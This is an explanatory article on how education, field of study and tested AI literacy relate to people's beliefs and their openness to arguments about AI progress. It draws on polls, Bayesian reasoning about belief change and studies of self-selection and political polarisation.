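# How education and field of study shape people's receptiveness to arguments about AI progress

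## What receptiveness to an argument about AI progress means

Receptiveness to an argument about progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is how much a person changes a belief about AI after encountering that argument. It is separate from what the person already believed and from whether they like the technology. People with different educational backgrounds often disagree about AI. Specialists and the general public give nearly opposite answers about whether it will benefit them, and computing students are more willing to use it than students of other subjects. Most surveys record what people think at one moment rather than how they respond to a reason to think otherwise, so they cannot show whether some kinds of education make people more or less open to evidence.

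A short exchange from 2026 shows how much a single reply can contain. An undergraduate posted the AI Futures Project's long scenario *AI 2040*, without comment, in a chat server for computer science students at their university. In July, Axios' *First look* (2026) described *AI 2040* as a call to slow the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction, but it rests on a forecast that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without that action.

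One student replied politely but was not persuaded. The student wrote that current systems are "prediction machines" and not intelligent in any way. The student also considered exponential growth possible but purely speculative, and thought the people behind the scenario were probably trying to sell the technology. After some back and forth, the two agreed only that AI already deserves the same regulation as other high-risk technologies.

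### Four kinds of claim

The remark about prediction machines concerns present capability, or what AI systems can do now. The remark itself only describes how language models (the systems behind chatbots) work, since their developers train them to predict the next piece of a text. The student went further and inferred from this what the models are able to do. The doubt about exponential growth concerns pace, which covers how fast the systems are improving and when they will reach a stated level. A forecast of that date is called a timeline. Claims about economic or social effects concern what AI will do to jobs, wages, schools and the like. Risk arguments hold that advanced AI could cause serious harm, up to human extinction, and so give people a reason to delay superintelligence.

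It is hard to guess from a person's view of one of these claims what they think of the others. *How my students think about AI*, by an American university instructor who writes as dvd, describes discussions with mostly non-technical students in global politics courses in the spring and summer of 2026. The students did not think AI was progressing rapidly, because chatbots had done their homework well enough since OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, and three years is a long time to a nineteen-year-old. Yet when the instructor asked whether AI would be able to do a particular task by a particular year, they often gave fairly early dates, and then denied that this was fast. At least a plurality also agreed that AI would have taken the jobs they hoped for by the time they graduated. They dismissed arguments about AI risk as science fiction, and as insincere, because they thought nobody would build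 something they expected to kill everyone.

These students would have looked like believers in powerful AI in a poll about jobs alone, but like sceptics in a poll about pace alone. dvd, a teacher who had openly argued with the class, was summarising many views, so the post shows that the combination occurs but is weak evidence of how common it is. Another instructor who replied to the post had seen some students persuaded by the risk arguments, though many were not.

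### Prior belief, attitude and change of belief

Prior beliefs also need to be distinguished from attitudes. A prior belief is the probability a person gives a claim before meeting the new argument. The student in the chat server evidently gave superintelligence by 2030 a low probability. An attitude is whether a person likes, fears or wants to use AI, and it need not follow from what they think AI can do. Attitudes can also be mixed. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a survey of 2,002 adults, found that 77% were enthusiastic about the possible benefits of chatbots and 70% were worried about the risks, so at least 47% were both.

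Receptiveness is a change in belief, and observing it requires measuring the belief before and after the argument. Nobody asked the student about regulation beforehand, so the agreement at the end may have been a concession or an opinion the student had held for years.

dvd comes closer to showing change. The class spent some time with GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, and afterwards the students granted that there had been progress since then. A history lesson worked the other way. On learning that computers beat people at chess before they were born, students wondered why so little had happened since. The instructor answered that chess programs are narrow and chatbots general, and they accepted this, by the instructor's account, because the person saying it also graded the exam. That last kind of assent is a problem for anyone measuring receptiveness, since a student or a survey respondent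 can agree out loud and believe what they believed before.

### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a standard for how much a belief ought to change. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A person at 10% holds odds of 1 to 9, and a person at 50% holds odds of 1 to 1. As the University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* sets it out:

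posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior odds are the odds a person should give a claim after seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose two people see evidence that is three times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. The first person starts at 10%, so their odds go from 1 to 9 to 3 to 9, a probability of 25%. The second starts at 50%, so their odds go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75%. Both gave the evidence equal weight, since each multiplied their odds by three, but the first moved 15 percentage points and the second moved 25.

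| Belief before | Odds before | After evidence with ratio 3 | Shift in points | After the same claim from a distrusted speaker (ratio 1.11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 25% | 15 | 11% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 75% | 25 | 53% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 96% | 6 | 91% |

How a researcher scores the change can therefore decide which group looks open-minded. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) lists several measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim, some based on ratios and some on differences, and they give different results here. The person who started at 50% moved more in percentage points, but the sceptic moved more as a ratio of probabilities, multiplying the starting figure by 2.5 against 1.5. Only the odds ratio is the same for both. If one academic field starts near 10% and another near 50%, an experiment that reports average shifts in points will make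 the second look more receptive even when both weigh the evidence identically. The two groups will also still disagree afterwards, at 25% and 75%, even if neither has been stubborn. A second, independent piece of evidence of the same strength would bring the sceptic only to 50%.

A listener's trust in the speaker affects the likelihood ratio. Suppose the only evidence is that a speaker asserts the claim, and the listener thinks there is an even chance that the speaker is reliable. A reliable speaker asserts the claim exactly when it is true, while an unreliable one guesses and asserts it half the time regardless. The listener then expects to hear the assertion with probability 0.75 if the claim is true (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) and 0.25 if it is false, which gives the ratio of three used above.

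A listener may instead suspect that these people are selling something. Suppose this listener gives the speaker a one in ten chance of being reliable and assumes that a salesman would make the claim whether or not it was true. The speaker is then certain to make the claim if it is true and has a 0.9 probability of making it if it is false. The likelihood ratio drops to 1.11, and a person who started at 10% ends at 11%. With no trust at all, the ratio is exactly one and the belief doesn't change. The arithmetic is correct, so any mistake is in the listener's estimate of the speaker, though an observer might call the listener closed-minded.

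The claim also changes the listener's opinion of the speaker. In the first version, both listeners start out thinking the speaker 50% likely to be reliable. The person who began at 10% should lower that estimate to 17%, because the speaker has said something that seemed improbable, while the person who began at 50% has no reason to change it. So the sceptic moves towards the claim but becomes harder for that speaker to persuade again. Group loyalty can further distort how listeners weigh the claim and the speaker, an effect psychologists call identity-protective reasoning. Who presents the evidence matters much less when listeners can reproduce a test result for themselves instead of taking someone's word.

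### Why a gap between fields does not show what training did

Suppose a survey finds that computer science students are more confident about AI than literature students. Their computer science courses may have made them more confident, or they may have chosen the subject because they already were. The second explanation is a selection effect, a difference that comes from who joins a group rather than from what they learn in it. Selection effects can also come from who leaves. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, the pollster Eileen Yam reported that 76% of AI experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of American adults. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, remarked that people who expected harm might not go into the field, and Yam added that they might not have stayed.

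Gender alone could produce a gap in optimism between fields of study. Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) reports that 22% of American men and 11% of women expected AI to affect society positively over the next 20 years. At those rates, about 20% of people in a field that is 80% male would expect a positive effect, compared with about 13% in a field that is 80% female, even if studying the field changed nobody's views. The gender difference also appears among AI experts. *AI experts are optimistic but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 63% of male experts and 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country.

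Age matters when a study compares students with professors, or one year's students with another's. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that young adults' worry about AI was still rising while their excitement had fallen.

AI use varies by field of study and is associated with attitudes to AI. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that field of study was the strongest predictor of whether students at Middlebury, an American liberal arts college, used AI. 87.4% of natural science students used it, compared with 53.8% of literature students, and use was higher among men. In Enock and Margetts' regression, regular use and being male predicted a more positive view of language models, but education had no detectable association with people's views (p = .876) after controlling for use, age, gender and politics. Their online sample was unusual, though, as 93% had already tried a chatbot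 and 59% had a degree.

Income and personal stakes are harder to isolate. Different degrees lead to different pay, and a well-paid engineer with savings can consider disruption more calmly than a trainee translator. dvd's students wanted a pause in deployment so that people like the translator could find other work. Those who had volunteered for a day-long AI workshop thought they would be the next Zuckerbergs because they were adapting, while their classmates failed. This combines a difference in stakes with a selection effect, probably within a single university.

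A one-off survey cannot separate the effect of a person's field from the effects of other traits that vary with it. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) surveyed 139 students and found those in computer science and data science more willing to adopt AI than the rest, with field accounting for about 13% of the variation in willingness. Willingness also differed by gender (p = .046). If men and women were unevenly spread across the fields, the difference between fields may partly reflect gender, and the difference between genders may partly reflect field. Controlling for gender and age helps because they come before the degree, but controlling for AI use and income can mislead because they may come after it. For example, if a computing course leads people to use AI daily, and daily use changes their minds, holding use constant removes part of the course's effect.

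Researchers have developed better designs for other questions. One is to survey the same people before and after their studies. *Changing Minds* (Goldstein and Kolerman Shemer, 2025) compared the politics of about 300,000 American students at entry and at graduation, adjusting for their earlier views and intended major. There was some selection, as left-leaning students tended to choose fields that moved students left, but the fields also had effects of their own. Relative to natural science, the humanities and social sciences moved students about 0.09 standard deviations to the left, and economics and business moved them about 0.14 to the right. For comparison, students from New York and Texas differ by 0.32 when they arrive. The evidence suggested that the effects came more from teaching than from classmates or expected earnings.

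Fischer found a smaller effect of training in Germany. Differences between eight fields came mostly from self-selection, except in economics, where training made students about 6.2 percentage points more likely to agree with liberal-democratic policy positions. Together, the two studies suggest that a degree can shift opinions modestly and that a large gap between fields is probably due in good part to self-selection.

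A lottery provides stronger evidence still. Swedish universities break ties at the admission cut-off by chance, so *The Cascade Identity* (Bengtsson and Engström, 2026) compares applicants with identical scores who were randomly admitted to different programmes. It uses donations in tax records to test whether business education makes people less generous or attracts people who already are. Business students at the cut-off gave no more or less than they would have given after their next-best option. The method covers only applicants at the cut-off, and the effect of a field always depends on what the person would have done instead. Studying computer science instead of physics may not change a person's views on AI, even if studying it instead of not going to university changes them a lot.

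None of these three studies measured beliefs about AI. A study that did would need two random draws. The admission lottery would decide which field each person studies, and a second draw would decide whether they then read an argument about AI or something unrelated. Researchers would ask each person how likely they think a specific claim is, before and after the reading, and compare the change in odds across fields.

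### Receptiveness and accuracy

Even that study would not show which group was right. On the Bayesian view set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a rational person proportions confidence to the total evidence, and people can fail to do this by moving too far as easily as by moving too little. Someone who goes from 10% to 60% on evidence with a likelihood ratio of three has treated the ratio as 13.5. An argument that would sound just as good if its conclusion were false has a ratio of one, so the correct response is to leave one's confidence unchanged.

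Experts sometimes offer such arguments. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outdo them. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, has since hired 55% more radiologists, and that Hinton has withdrawn the prediction. The clinic also runs more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, so its hiring is evidence against the claim about jobs but doesn't show how well AI reads scans. A medical student who ignored Hinton's advice chose well, but may have been wrong to doubt that AI would become good at reading scans.

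Resistance can also be a mistake. dvd calls the students' sense that little had changed objectively wrong, and it is hard to reconcile with the early dates they themselves gave for future tasks. Some of them had reached this view reasonably, by trusting professors who kept telling them the technology was unreliable.

The reply in the chat server was uneven in the same way. Asking for evidence that growth will continue is a fair response to any forecast for 2030. The suspicion of a sales pitch makes more sense for a company with a product than for the AI Futures Project, which Axios describes as a nonprofit. "Prediction machines" is the weakest of the three objections, because knowing what developers trained a system to do isn't enough to tell what it can do, and anyone can test that by giving it a task.

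## Level of education and knowledge of AI

In American polls, people with a university degree are more excited about AI than people without one, and among workers they are more than twice as likely to use it on the job. But people who do well on tests of AI knowledge tend to be less willing to hand tasks to AI than people who do badly, even though they rate it as more capable. General education and AI literacy (tested knowledge of how AI systems work) should therefore be considered separately. Neither line of research measures how receptive people are to arguments about AI progress.

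### Graduates and non-graduates

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 American adults conducted in March, gives a detailed breakdown by education. It compares people who have a four-year degree with everyone else, including people who started college but didn't finish.

| Answer | What it mainly measures | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|---|
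| Very or somewhat excited about AI | Attitude | 43% | 31% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | Attitude | 86% | 77% |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | Attitude | 80% | 71% |
| AI will do more good than harm in my daily life | Expected effects | 40% | 31% |
| AI will do more good than harm in health care | Expected effects | 50% | 39% |
| AI will do more good than harm in education | Expected effects | 28% | 27% |
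| AI will reduce the number of jobs | Expected effects | 73% | 68% |
| AI's information is hardly ever trustworthy | Present capability | 19% | 32% |
| AI is developing faster than I expected | Pace | 53% | 50% |
| I use AI in my job (workers only) | Behaviour | 50% | 22% |

The poll's margin of error is 3.3 percentage points for the whole sample, but comparisons between two parts of the sample are less precise. Even if graduates made up half the sample, a gap between figures near 50% would have to be about 6 or 7 points to exceed the margin of error. The gaps in excitement, trust and use at work are large enough, but the gaps on jobs and pace are too small, so the poll is not good evidence that graduates and non-graduates differ on either.

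Graduates were both more excited and more concerned than non-graduates. Both can be true because non-graduates were more often detached from the subject, with 22% thinking AI had no impact at all on their daily lives, compared with 7% of graduates. The two groups were almost equally likely to be strongly concerned, at 39% and 38%, whereas the parties were 21 points apart.

Pew Research Center's reports from the summer of 2026 break answers down by income and age instead of education. Income is a rough substitute, since graduates tend to earn more. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 34% of upper-income adults expected AI to affect them positively over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of lower-income adults. Lower-income adults were also more likely to be unsure (27% against 11%). These results fit the Quinnipiac pattern, although income can affect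 attitudes independently of education.

Graduates look more pessimistic when pollsters ask about society's institutions. Elon University's *Patterns in the poll data* summarises a survey about the effects of AI by 2040. People with a degree were more likely than people with a high-school education or less to expect more harm than good in privacy, elections, universities, wealth inequality and civility. A graduate can, without contradiction, expect AI to speed up their own work and to damage politics. So education will go with optimism in a poll that asks only about daily life, but with pessimism in one that asks only about elections.

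Graduates' worries have also changed quickly. The share who feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from 8% in 2021 to 20% in 2023, according to the Gallup figures in WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds*. ChatGPT came out between the two polls. Of the poll results, this rise comes closest to showing a response to evidence, and it suggests that graduates' views as a group were not fixed. However, the polls measured worry rather than a stated probability, and many things besides the evidence about AI could have caused the change, including news coverage.

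### Attitude and capability in the same poll

None of these questions is directly about whether AI can do a particular thing. Quinnipiac came closest when it asked how often people could trust information from AI. Non-graduates were more likely to answer "hardly ever", but similar shares of graduates (22%) and non-graduates (19%) trusted it most or almost all of the time. Most graduates (58%) chose "only some of the time", compared with 44% of non-graduates. That is a reasonable answer about systems that are reliable on some subjects but not others, and it is hard to classify as either belief or scepticism.

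The question about pace is hard to interpret because Quinnipiac asked people to compare AI's development with their own expectations. Someone who expected rapid progress and thinks it has happened would answer "about as fast as expected", and so would someone who expected very little and thinks very little has happened. But people who answered "faster" were saying that they had underestimated the pace. About half of both graduates and non-graduates gave that answer, while only 5% of graduates and 9% of non-graduates said that AI was developing more slowly than they had expected.

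Pew asked a different question about speed: whether AI is advancing too quickly. About two-thirds of adults told Gottfried and colleagues that it is, and 2% said it is advancing too slowly. A person could hold the attitude that AI is advancing too quickly because they expect superintelligence by 2030, or because they think companies are pushing unreliable products into schools.

Questions about danger have the same ambiguity. Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But a person who puts the chance of extinction at 3% can sensibly be very concerned, while a person who puts it at 30% may try not to think about it. The poll shows that most Americans are worried, but not how many of them think the risk arguments are probably correct.

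Quinnipiac's March poll also measured attitudes to AI separately from beliefs about its capability. It asked people to suppose that someone had proved an AI tool more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, and then asked whose reading they would want. 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI. Wanting both makes sense if a doctor might catch the AI's remaining errors, but the 14% chose the reader they had been told to suppose was less accurate. Non-graduates were more likely than graduates to want only the human (16% against 10%), though the gap is small. Better evidence of accuracy would probably do little to persuade people who want only the human, because they gave that answer while supposing that the AI was more accurate.

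### People who say they know a lot about AI

Many surveys measure knowledge by asking people how much they know. In the March poll, 55% of graduates said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 39% of non-graduates. Only 9% of graduates said they knew hardly anything, compared with 25% of non-graduates.

People who said they knew a great deal about AI were more often excited (44% against 12%) and more often very concerned (50% against 31%) than those who said they knew hardly anything. They were also more likely to think that the people leading AI development did not represent their interests (64% against 29%). Gottfried and colleagues found that how much people had heard about AI mattered less. Of those who had heard a lot, 39% expected it to be bad for society, compared with 41% of those who had heard a little. Those who had heard a lot were more often positive and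 less often unsure. Half of the small group who had heard nothing were unsure, so hearing more about AI seems to be linked more to having an opinion than to which opinion people have.

Self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge because it includes confidence, so researchers have to test people to find out what they know. In a Quinnipiac poll, 22% of the youngest adults said they knew a great deal about AI, compared with 3% of those born before 1946, and some of that difference probably comes from familiarity with apps. Non-graduates claimed less knowledge of AI than graduates did, but were somewhat more likely to be very confident that they could spot an AI-generated video.

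### What tested knowledge predicts

*Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found in most of its seven studies that people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. Most people would not predict this. When the researchers asked 301 people online whether those who knew more about AI would want to use it more, 64% said yes and 17% said the opposite. All 36 executives they surveyed at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about the technology.

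The researchers used two multiple-choice tests. They wrote the first themselves, with 25 questions on where companies use AI, how it works, good practice and regulation. For the second, they had two chatbots both write a question on each of 17 published AI skills, and kept the better question for each skill. Their first study compared 27 countries and, instead of a test, used an index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity to measure national AI literacy.

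| Study | Participants | What they measured | Variation that literacy accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with four favourable statements about AI | 36% |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for assignments | 5% |
| 3 | 401 online workers | Use of AI tools in the past six months | 8% |
| 4 | 1,006 Americans, chosen to match the population | Preference for AI over a human on 5 tasks | 10% |
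| 5 | 1,000 online participants | Agreement with the four statements from study 1 | 0.5% |
| 6 | 1,099 online workers | Preference for AI over a human on 26 tasks | 4% |
| 7 | 1,006 members of a consumer panel | Preference for AI over a human on 10 tasks | Direction depends on the task |

The percentages in the last column are calculated from the test statistics that Tully and colleagues report. The link is real but usually weak. Literacy accounts for between half a percent and about a tenth of the variation in willingness among individuals. Many people with high scores, and many with low scores, didn't fit the overall pattern of keener use among those with lower literacy.

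The study of undergraduates measured willingness by asking students how much they would use ChatGPT for four assignments, including a love poem set in Venice and a report on the causes of the First World War. The students first took the 25-question test and saw a one-page essay ChatGPT had written about a recent war. They then answered for each assignment on a five-point scale, from not using the chatbot at all to submitting its work unchanged. Each extra correct answer on the test was associated with a rating about 0.05 points lower. Over the full range of scores, from 3 to 24, that adds up to roughly one point, such as the difference between having the chatbot write a first draft and only asking it for ideas.

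In study 3, Tully and colleagues measured general knowledge with 20 questions on history, biology, geography and literature, and found that it correlated positively with AI literacy (0.51). People with more of either kind of knowledge tended to use AI less. AI literacy still predicted less use after the researchers controlled for general knowledge, but people with higher AI literacy scored higher on a measure of readiness to adopt new technology in general. In the polls, graduates use AI more at work than non-graduates, while people with more general knowledge, at least in this sample of online workers, used AI tools less. One likely reason is that graduates' jobs involve more writing and analysis, where chatbots are useful and employers often supply them.

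### Magic, awe and the choice of task

Tully and colleagues attribute the link to how AI appears to people who don't know how it works. If a program predicts which jokes will be funny, these people may suppose that it has a sense of humour, which seems magical. Someone who knows that the program matches patterns in a large set of jokes can see how it makes these predictions without a sense of humour. On this account, the feeling of magic produces awe, which makes people want to use the product.

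To test this, the researchers asked people in study 4 how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People with lower test scores agreed more, and those who agreed more were keener on AI, so seeing AI as magical statistically accounted for part of the link between low scores and keenness. In study 5 the researchers also asked about awe, including whether thinking about AI gave people goosebumps. People with lower scores again saw AI as more magical, those who saw it as more magical felt more awe, and those who felt more awe were more willing to use it.

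The theory also predicts that the link will weaken for tasks that do not seem to need a human mind, and it did. In study 6, the difference between people with high and low scores was smaller on tasks that other participants had rated as more objective. In study 7, a stricter test, the researchers randomly assigned people to consider either ten tasks that call for distinctly human qualities or ten matching tasks that don't. In news reporting, for example, one group considered who should write an opinionated editorial and the other considered who should check facts and sources. People with lower scores were again more favourable to AI for the distinctly human tasks, but people with higher scores were more favourable for the other tasks.

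This supports the explanation, but only the tasks were randomly assigned. Tully and colleagues did not teach participants about AI to see whether it would then seem less magical, and they say future research should test this. Their warning that demystifying AI could reduce its appeal is therefore a hypothesis about the effect of teaching, based on comparisons between people who already differed in their knowledge of AI.

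Careless answering could also explain some of the pattern. People who click at random get low test scores, and their ratings average out near the middle of each scale. Reported use in study 3 was low, about 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, so random answers would have looked like unusually heavy use by people who knew little. But carelessness probably isn't the whole explanation, because the researchers screened out people who failed attention checks in most of the studies, and the result among undergraduates held when they excluded those who failed.

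### Why willingness to use AI is not acceptance of an argument

Tully and colleagues define AI receptivity as a person's inclination to use AI. This attitude is different from receptiveness to arguments about AI progress. A student who thinks the technology has peaked may still let a chatbot write an essay because the assignment is boring. A programmer may find the case for rapid progress convincing and refuse to use AI for that reason.

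Study 5 shows the difference in numbers. As well as willingness, the researchers measured how capable people thought AI was at seven tasks, from composing a song to piloting a plane, and how much they feared it. Take two people, one of whom answered 15 of the 17 questions correctly and one of whom answered 10. On seven-point scales, the results imply that the person with the higher score would, on average:

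- rate AI about 0.35 points more capable
- fear its effects on humanity about 0.45 points less
- be about 0.2 points less favourable to AI products and services

A marketing department would call the second person more receptive, but the first person starts closer to accepting a claim that AI can do a great deal. These differences are small and concern prior beliefs. No participant in any of the seven studies read an argument about AI progress and then gave a new estimate, so the studies can't show whose estimate would change more.

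One of the four statements in studies 1 and 5, that AI products and services "will profoundly change my daily life in the next 3-5 years", is about the future. People in countries with lower AI literacy were more likely to agree with it. That could mean that knowing less makes people expect faster change, but Ipsos, a polling company, collected the answers in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT, and the index of AI literacy largely reflects the size of a country's AI industry. The relationship held when Tully and colleagues controlled for income, education and life expectancy, but with only 27 countries, they could not rule out many other differences between countries as explanations.

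People who know how a system works can draw opposite conclusions about it. The computer science student who called language models prediction machines concluded from this that they are unintelligent. According to Tully and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy use the same sort of knowledge to understand how a machine can do a task without having human qualities. This would explain why these people rated AI as more capable but found it less magical.

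Tested and self-rated knowledge also relate differently to fear. People with higher test scores feared AI less, while people who told Quinnipiac they knew a great deal were the most likely to be very concerned. The surveys used different questions and took place at least a year apart, so the difference between testing and self-rating may not fully explain the contrast. The contrast is still a good reason to distrust any claim that people worry about AI because they don't understand it, or that they would worry more if they did, unless the person making the claim explains how they measured understanding.

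### AI experts compared with the public

AI experts, whose knowledge of AI exceeds the public's by much more than a few marks on a test, are also more positive about it. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 people who had written papers for or presented at any of 21 AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, and 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public.

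These findings are mostly about attitudes, and the answers about jobs show why attitudes are a bad guide to what each group thinks AI will be able to do. Overall, 64% of the public and 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, which makes the public look more impressed by AI. But 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, which suggests the opposite. About three-quarters of both groups expected fewer jobs for cashiers. An expert might expect AI to drive trucks well and the economy to create other work, and so think highly of the technology without predicting large job losses overall.

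Experts and the public also had similar levels of concern about some of AI's faults, even though experts were much more hopeful about the future. Among experts, 70% were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 66% of the public, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions.

The public's view on jobs has since changed. By June 2026, 71% of adults expected fewer jobs, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). The experts answered in 2024, so their views may have changed too.

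Some of the gap between experts and the public comes from who the experts were rather than from their knowledge. Men made up 74% of the experts and were far more optimistic than the women. If the sample had been half women, and men and women had each answered as before, about 50% would have expected a positive national effect instead of 56%. That accounts for only a small part of the 39-point gap. Nearly all the experts had degrees, but graduates and non-graduates in the Quinnipiac poll mostly differed by around 10 points, so general education probably doesn't account for most of the gap either.

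The rest could come from knowledge, or from the fact that these people had chosen to work on AI and stood to gain from its success. Where experts work seems to matter, at least for trust in companies. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts in private business. Both groups work on AI, so their disagreement can't simply come from one group knowing about it and the other not. The sample also has limits. Only 12% of the people on the researchers' list completed the survey, 40% of the respondents were students, and the conferences ranged from technical research meetings to business events and discussions of ethics.

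People with technical training can view AI favourably without expecting human-level AI soon. In a 2018 survey of Americans by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), people with degrees in computer science or engineering expected human-level AI somewhat later than other people did. Those answers predate ChatGPT by four years, so they are a poor guide to what engineers expect today.

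## Prior beliefs, trust and group identity

Education can widen the gap between groups while leaving average opinion almost unchanged. If more schooling made Democrats more worried about a technology and Republicans less worried, the two shifts could cancel out in a poll that compared only graduates with non-graduates. Researchers have found that gaps between groups widen with education in American opinion on climate change and human evolution. One common explanation is that education makes people better at defending what their group already believes. Whether this applies to AI depends partly on whether groups have taken sides on it. In the United States, they began to do so more clearly in 2026.

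### Why education might widen disagreement

The argument runs as follows:

1. On some questions a political or religious group has taken a side, and its members know which side.
2. A member who disagrees risks their standing in the group, while being wrong often costs that person nothing. Someone who rejects the Big Bang can get through the day perfectly well.
3. People therefore look for, interpret and remember information in ways that protect the group's answer. This is identity-protective reasoning.
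4. Education improves the skills this takes, such as spotting the flaws in an unwelcome study.

If all four are true, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' beliefs should widen as education increases.

The second premise, and therefore the argument, fits claims about AI risk better than claims about a person's own work. A mistaken belief about human extinction does an individual little harm, but a translator who wrongly decides that AI can't translate may train for a job that disappears.

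Drummond and Fischhoff (2017), in *Individuals with greater science literacy and education have more polarized beliefs*, tested whether political and religious groups differ more in their beliefs at higher levels of education. They used data from the 2006 and 2010 rounds of the General Social Survey, a nationally representative survey of Americans. They measured education in three ways: highest qualification, whether the person had taken science courses at both high school and college, and score on a science quiz from 0 to 11. Respondents also rated their politics on a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, and described their religion as liberal, moderate or fundamentalist. Because they ran so many tests, they discussed only results with p < 0.01.

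| Issue | Political gap wider among people with more | Religious gap wider among people with more |
|---|---|---|
| Funding stem cell research | Education, science courses, science literacy | Education, science literacy |
| The Big Bang | Education, science courses | Education, science courses |
| Human evolution | Education, science courses, science literacy | Education, science courses |
| Climate change | Science courses, science literacy | No clear difference |
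| Nanotechnology | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Genetically modified food | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Each step towards the conservative end of the scale lowered the odds of accepting human evolution, and it lowered them by a further 24% among people who had taken the science courses. Over the six steps from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, that additional reduction compounds to a factor of about five.

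The climate result is weaker than its fame suggests. It comes from only 141 people, and the survey asked how much climate change concerned them, assuming it was happening, so it measured worry more than belief. General education did not significantly widen the gap.

Nanotechnology is the most useful comparison for AI. Religious fundamentalists were less favourable to it than religious liberals, but the gap was no wider among more educated people. Drummond and Fischhoff suggest that religious groups had not publicised their positions enough for most members to know them, even the well educated ones. A difference between groups may not widen with education if people don't know their own group's position.

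Trust in science had a separate effect. People with more confidence in the scientific community were more likely to accept its conclusions on all five issues where the full comparison was possible, and the simple correlation for climate change was in the same direction. The effect did not differ detectably between liberals and conservatives, or between people with more and less education. This is a correlation, and some people may trust scientists because they already agree with them.

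### A Bayesian explanation of the same pattern

The gap between liberals and conservatives can also widen with education without anyone protecting a group identity. Educated liberals and conservatives may have different prior beliefs, trust different sources, and read more of what those sources publish.

Suppose a liberal and a conservative both give a claim a 50% chance of being true. The liberal trusts sources that support the claim and the conservative trusts sources that reject it, so one of them trusts the wrong sources. Both update by Bayes' rule, and each trusted report triples the liberal's odds that the claim is true and divides the conservative's by three. After one report, they are at 75% and 25%. After three independent reports, they are at 96% and 4%. If education leads people to read three reports instead of one, the gap grows from 50 points to 93, even though both weigh the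 reports by the same rule.

Science knowledge seems to make people pay more attention to who is speaking. *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* reports an experiment in which participants rated scientific claims that someone else disputed. Only participants with greater scientific literacy took account of whether the person disputing the claim had relevant expertise or a vested interest. This is good reasoning, but it could widen a political gap if liberals and conservatives disagree about who has a vested interest.

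We cannot tell from Drummond and Fischhoff's data which of these explanations is right, because the survey recorded beliefs only once. A better test would record people's prior beliefs and their trust in a source, and then show everyone the same finding from that source. Two people with the same prior and the same trust should change their odds by the same factor, whatever their politics. If party still predicted the change, and did so more strongly among graduates, that would support the identity-protective account.

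People may find fault with studies whose conclusions they dislike without being biased, since a Bayesian also trusts a source less after it makes a claim that seems improbable. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking people to judge a study's method before revealing its result.

Experiments that measure beliefs before and after people see evidence suggest that it seldom entrenches their existing views. *Contested science* reports that after seeing evidence, 11.9% of participants became more extreme in the direction they already leaned on climate change, and 8.8% did so on nanotechnology. Some of them may have interpreted the evidence fairly, so these figures could overstate how often people were defending a prior belief.

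### Party divisions over AI

In late 2024, AI seemed less tied to political identity than evolution, and closer to nanotechnology in that respect. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Among those who read no political message, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs and 64% wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Yet the main parties' platforms and their leaders' Facebook posts hardly mentioned the subject.

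Battiston and colleagues had some participants read an invented politician's statement about the economic effects of AI and automation, which was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced. The statements mostly weakened prior beliefs, whereas they should have hardened them if people mainly defended what they already thought. The optimistic statement's effect on demand for intervention came entirely from pessimists, and the pessimistic statement raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. They found no significant differences by political ideology, but opinion became more polarised in a few groups, including people over 65, people who disliked technology and people whose jobs were highly exposed to AI.

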